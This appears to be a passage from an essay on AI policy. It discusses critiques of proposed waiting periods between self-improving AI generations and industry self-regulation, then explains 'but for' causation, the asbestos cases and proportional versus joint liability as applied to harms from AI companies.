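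Some critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that once AI began to improve itself, it would need six more generations to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days at each generation would add a total delay of 84 days. Häggström wants companies to stop, which Amodei considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei also argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

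Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. A limit can help the leading company by keeping rivals from overtaking it, or hurt it by letting them catch up while it waits. Either way, a company that helps choose the limit has an interest in the result, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

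### When every defendant would have made no difference

Rules set in advance won't prevent every harm, so courts will have to decide who pays for the rest. They usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. This "but for" test applies the counterfactual definition to one person and one injury. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist would have been unhurt had the driver stopped, and the driver is liable.

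The test fails for the worker at the five asbestos mines, because each owner can prove that the other four were enough to cause the cancer. If the court accepts this from all five, the worker gets nothing, and each owner is better off because the others were careless too. Courts in several countries have rejected that result. Some American courts ask instead whether a defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

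In real asbestos cases, it is often also impossible to tell which exposure caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had breathed the dust while working for more than one negligent employer. Doctors could not tell which employer's dust had caused the cancer, so none of the claims could pass the "but for" test. Britain's highest court held the employers liable anyway, because each had materially increased the risk.

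In 2006 the same court ruled that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Within three months, Parliament changed the law for mesothelioma so that a victim could collect the whole amount from any one of the responsible employers, which could then seek contributions from the others. The choice between these rules matters most when one of the responsible parties can't pay. Suppose three AI companies are 50%, 30% and 20% responsible for a loss of $10 million, and the first is bankrupt. If each owes only its share, the victim gets $5 million. If each is liable for the whole, the victim can still get $10 million, but the 20% company may have to pay far more than its $2 million share.

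Amodei prefers the first approach. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says AI companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, in proportion to their fault. He adds that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability is not enough without regulation.

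Dropping the "but for" test would help most when several companies were careless and each blames the others. For example, two companies that had both removed their safeguards could no longer escape liability by pointing to each other's models. It would help much less with information aggregation, because the people who published the separate harmless facts did nothing wrong. It might not help with risk creep if every release met the standard of care at the time. No court can make a company pay more than it has, so for the largest disasters the threat of a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a limit that applies beforehand.
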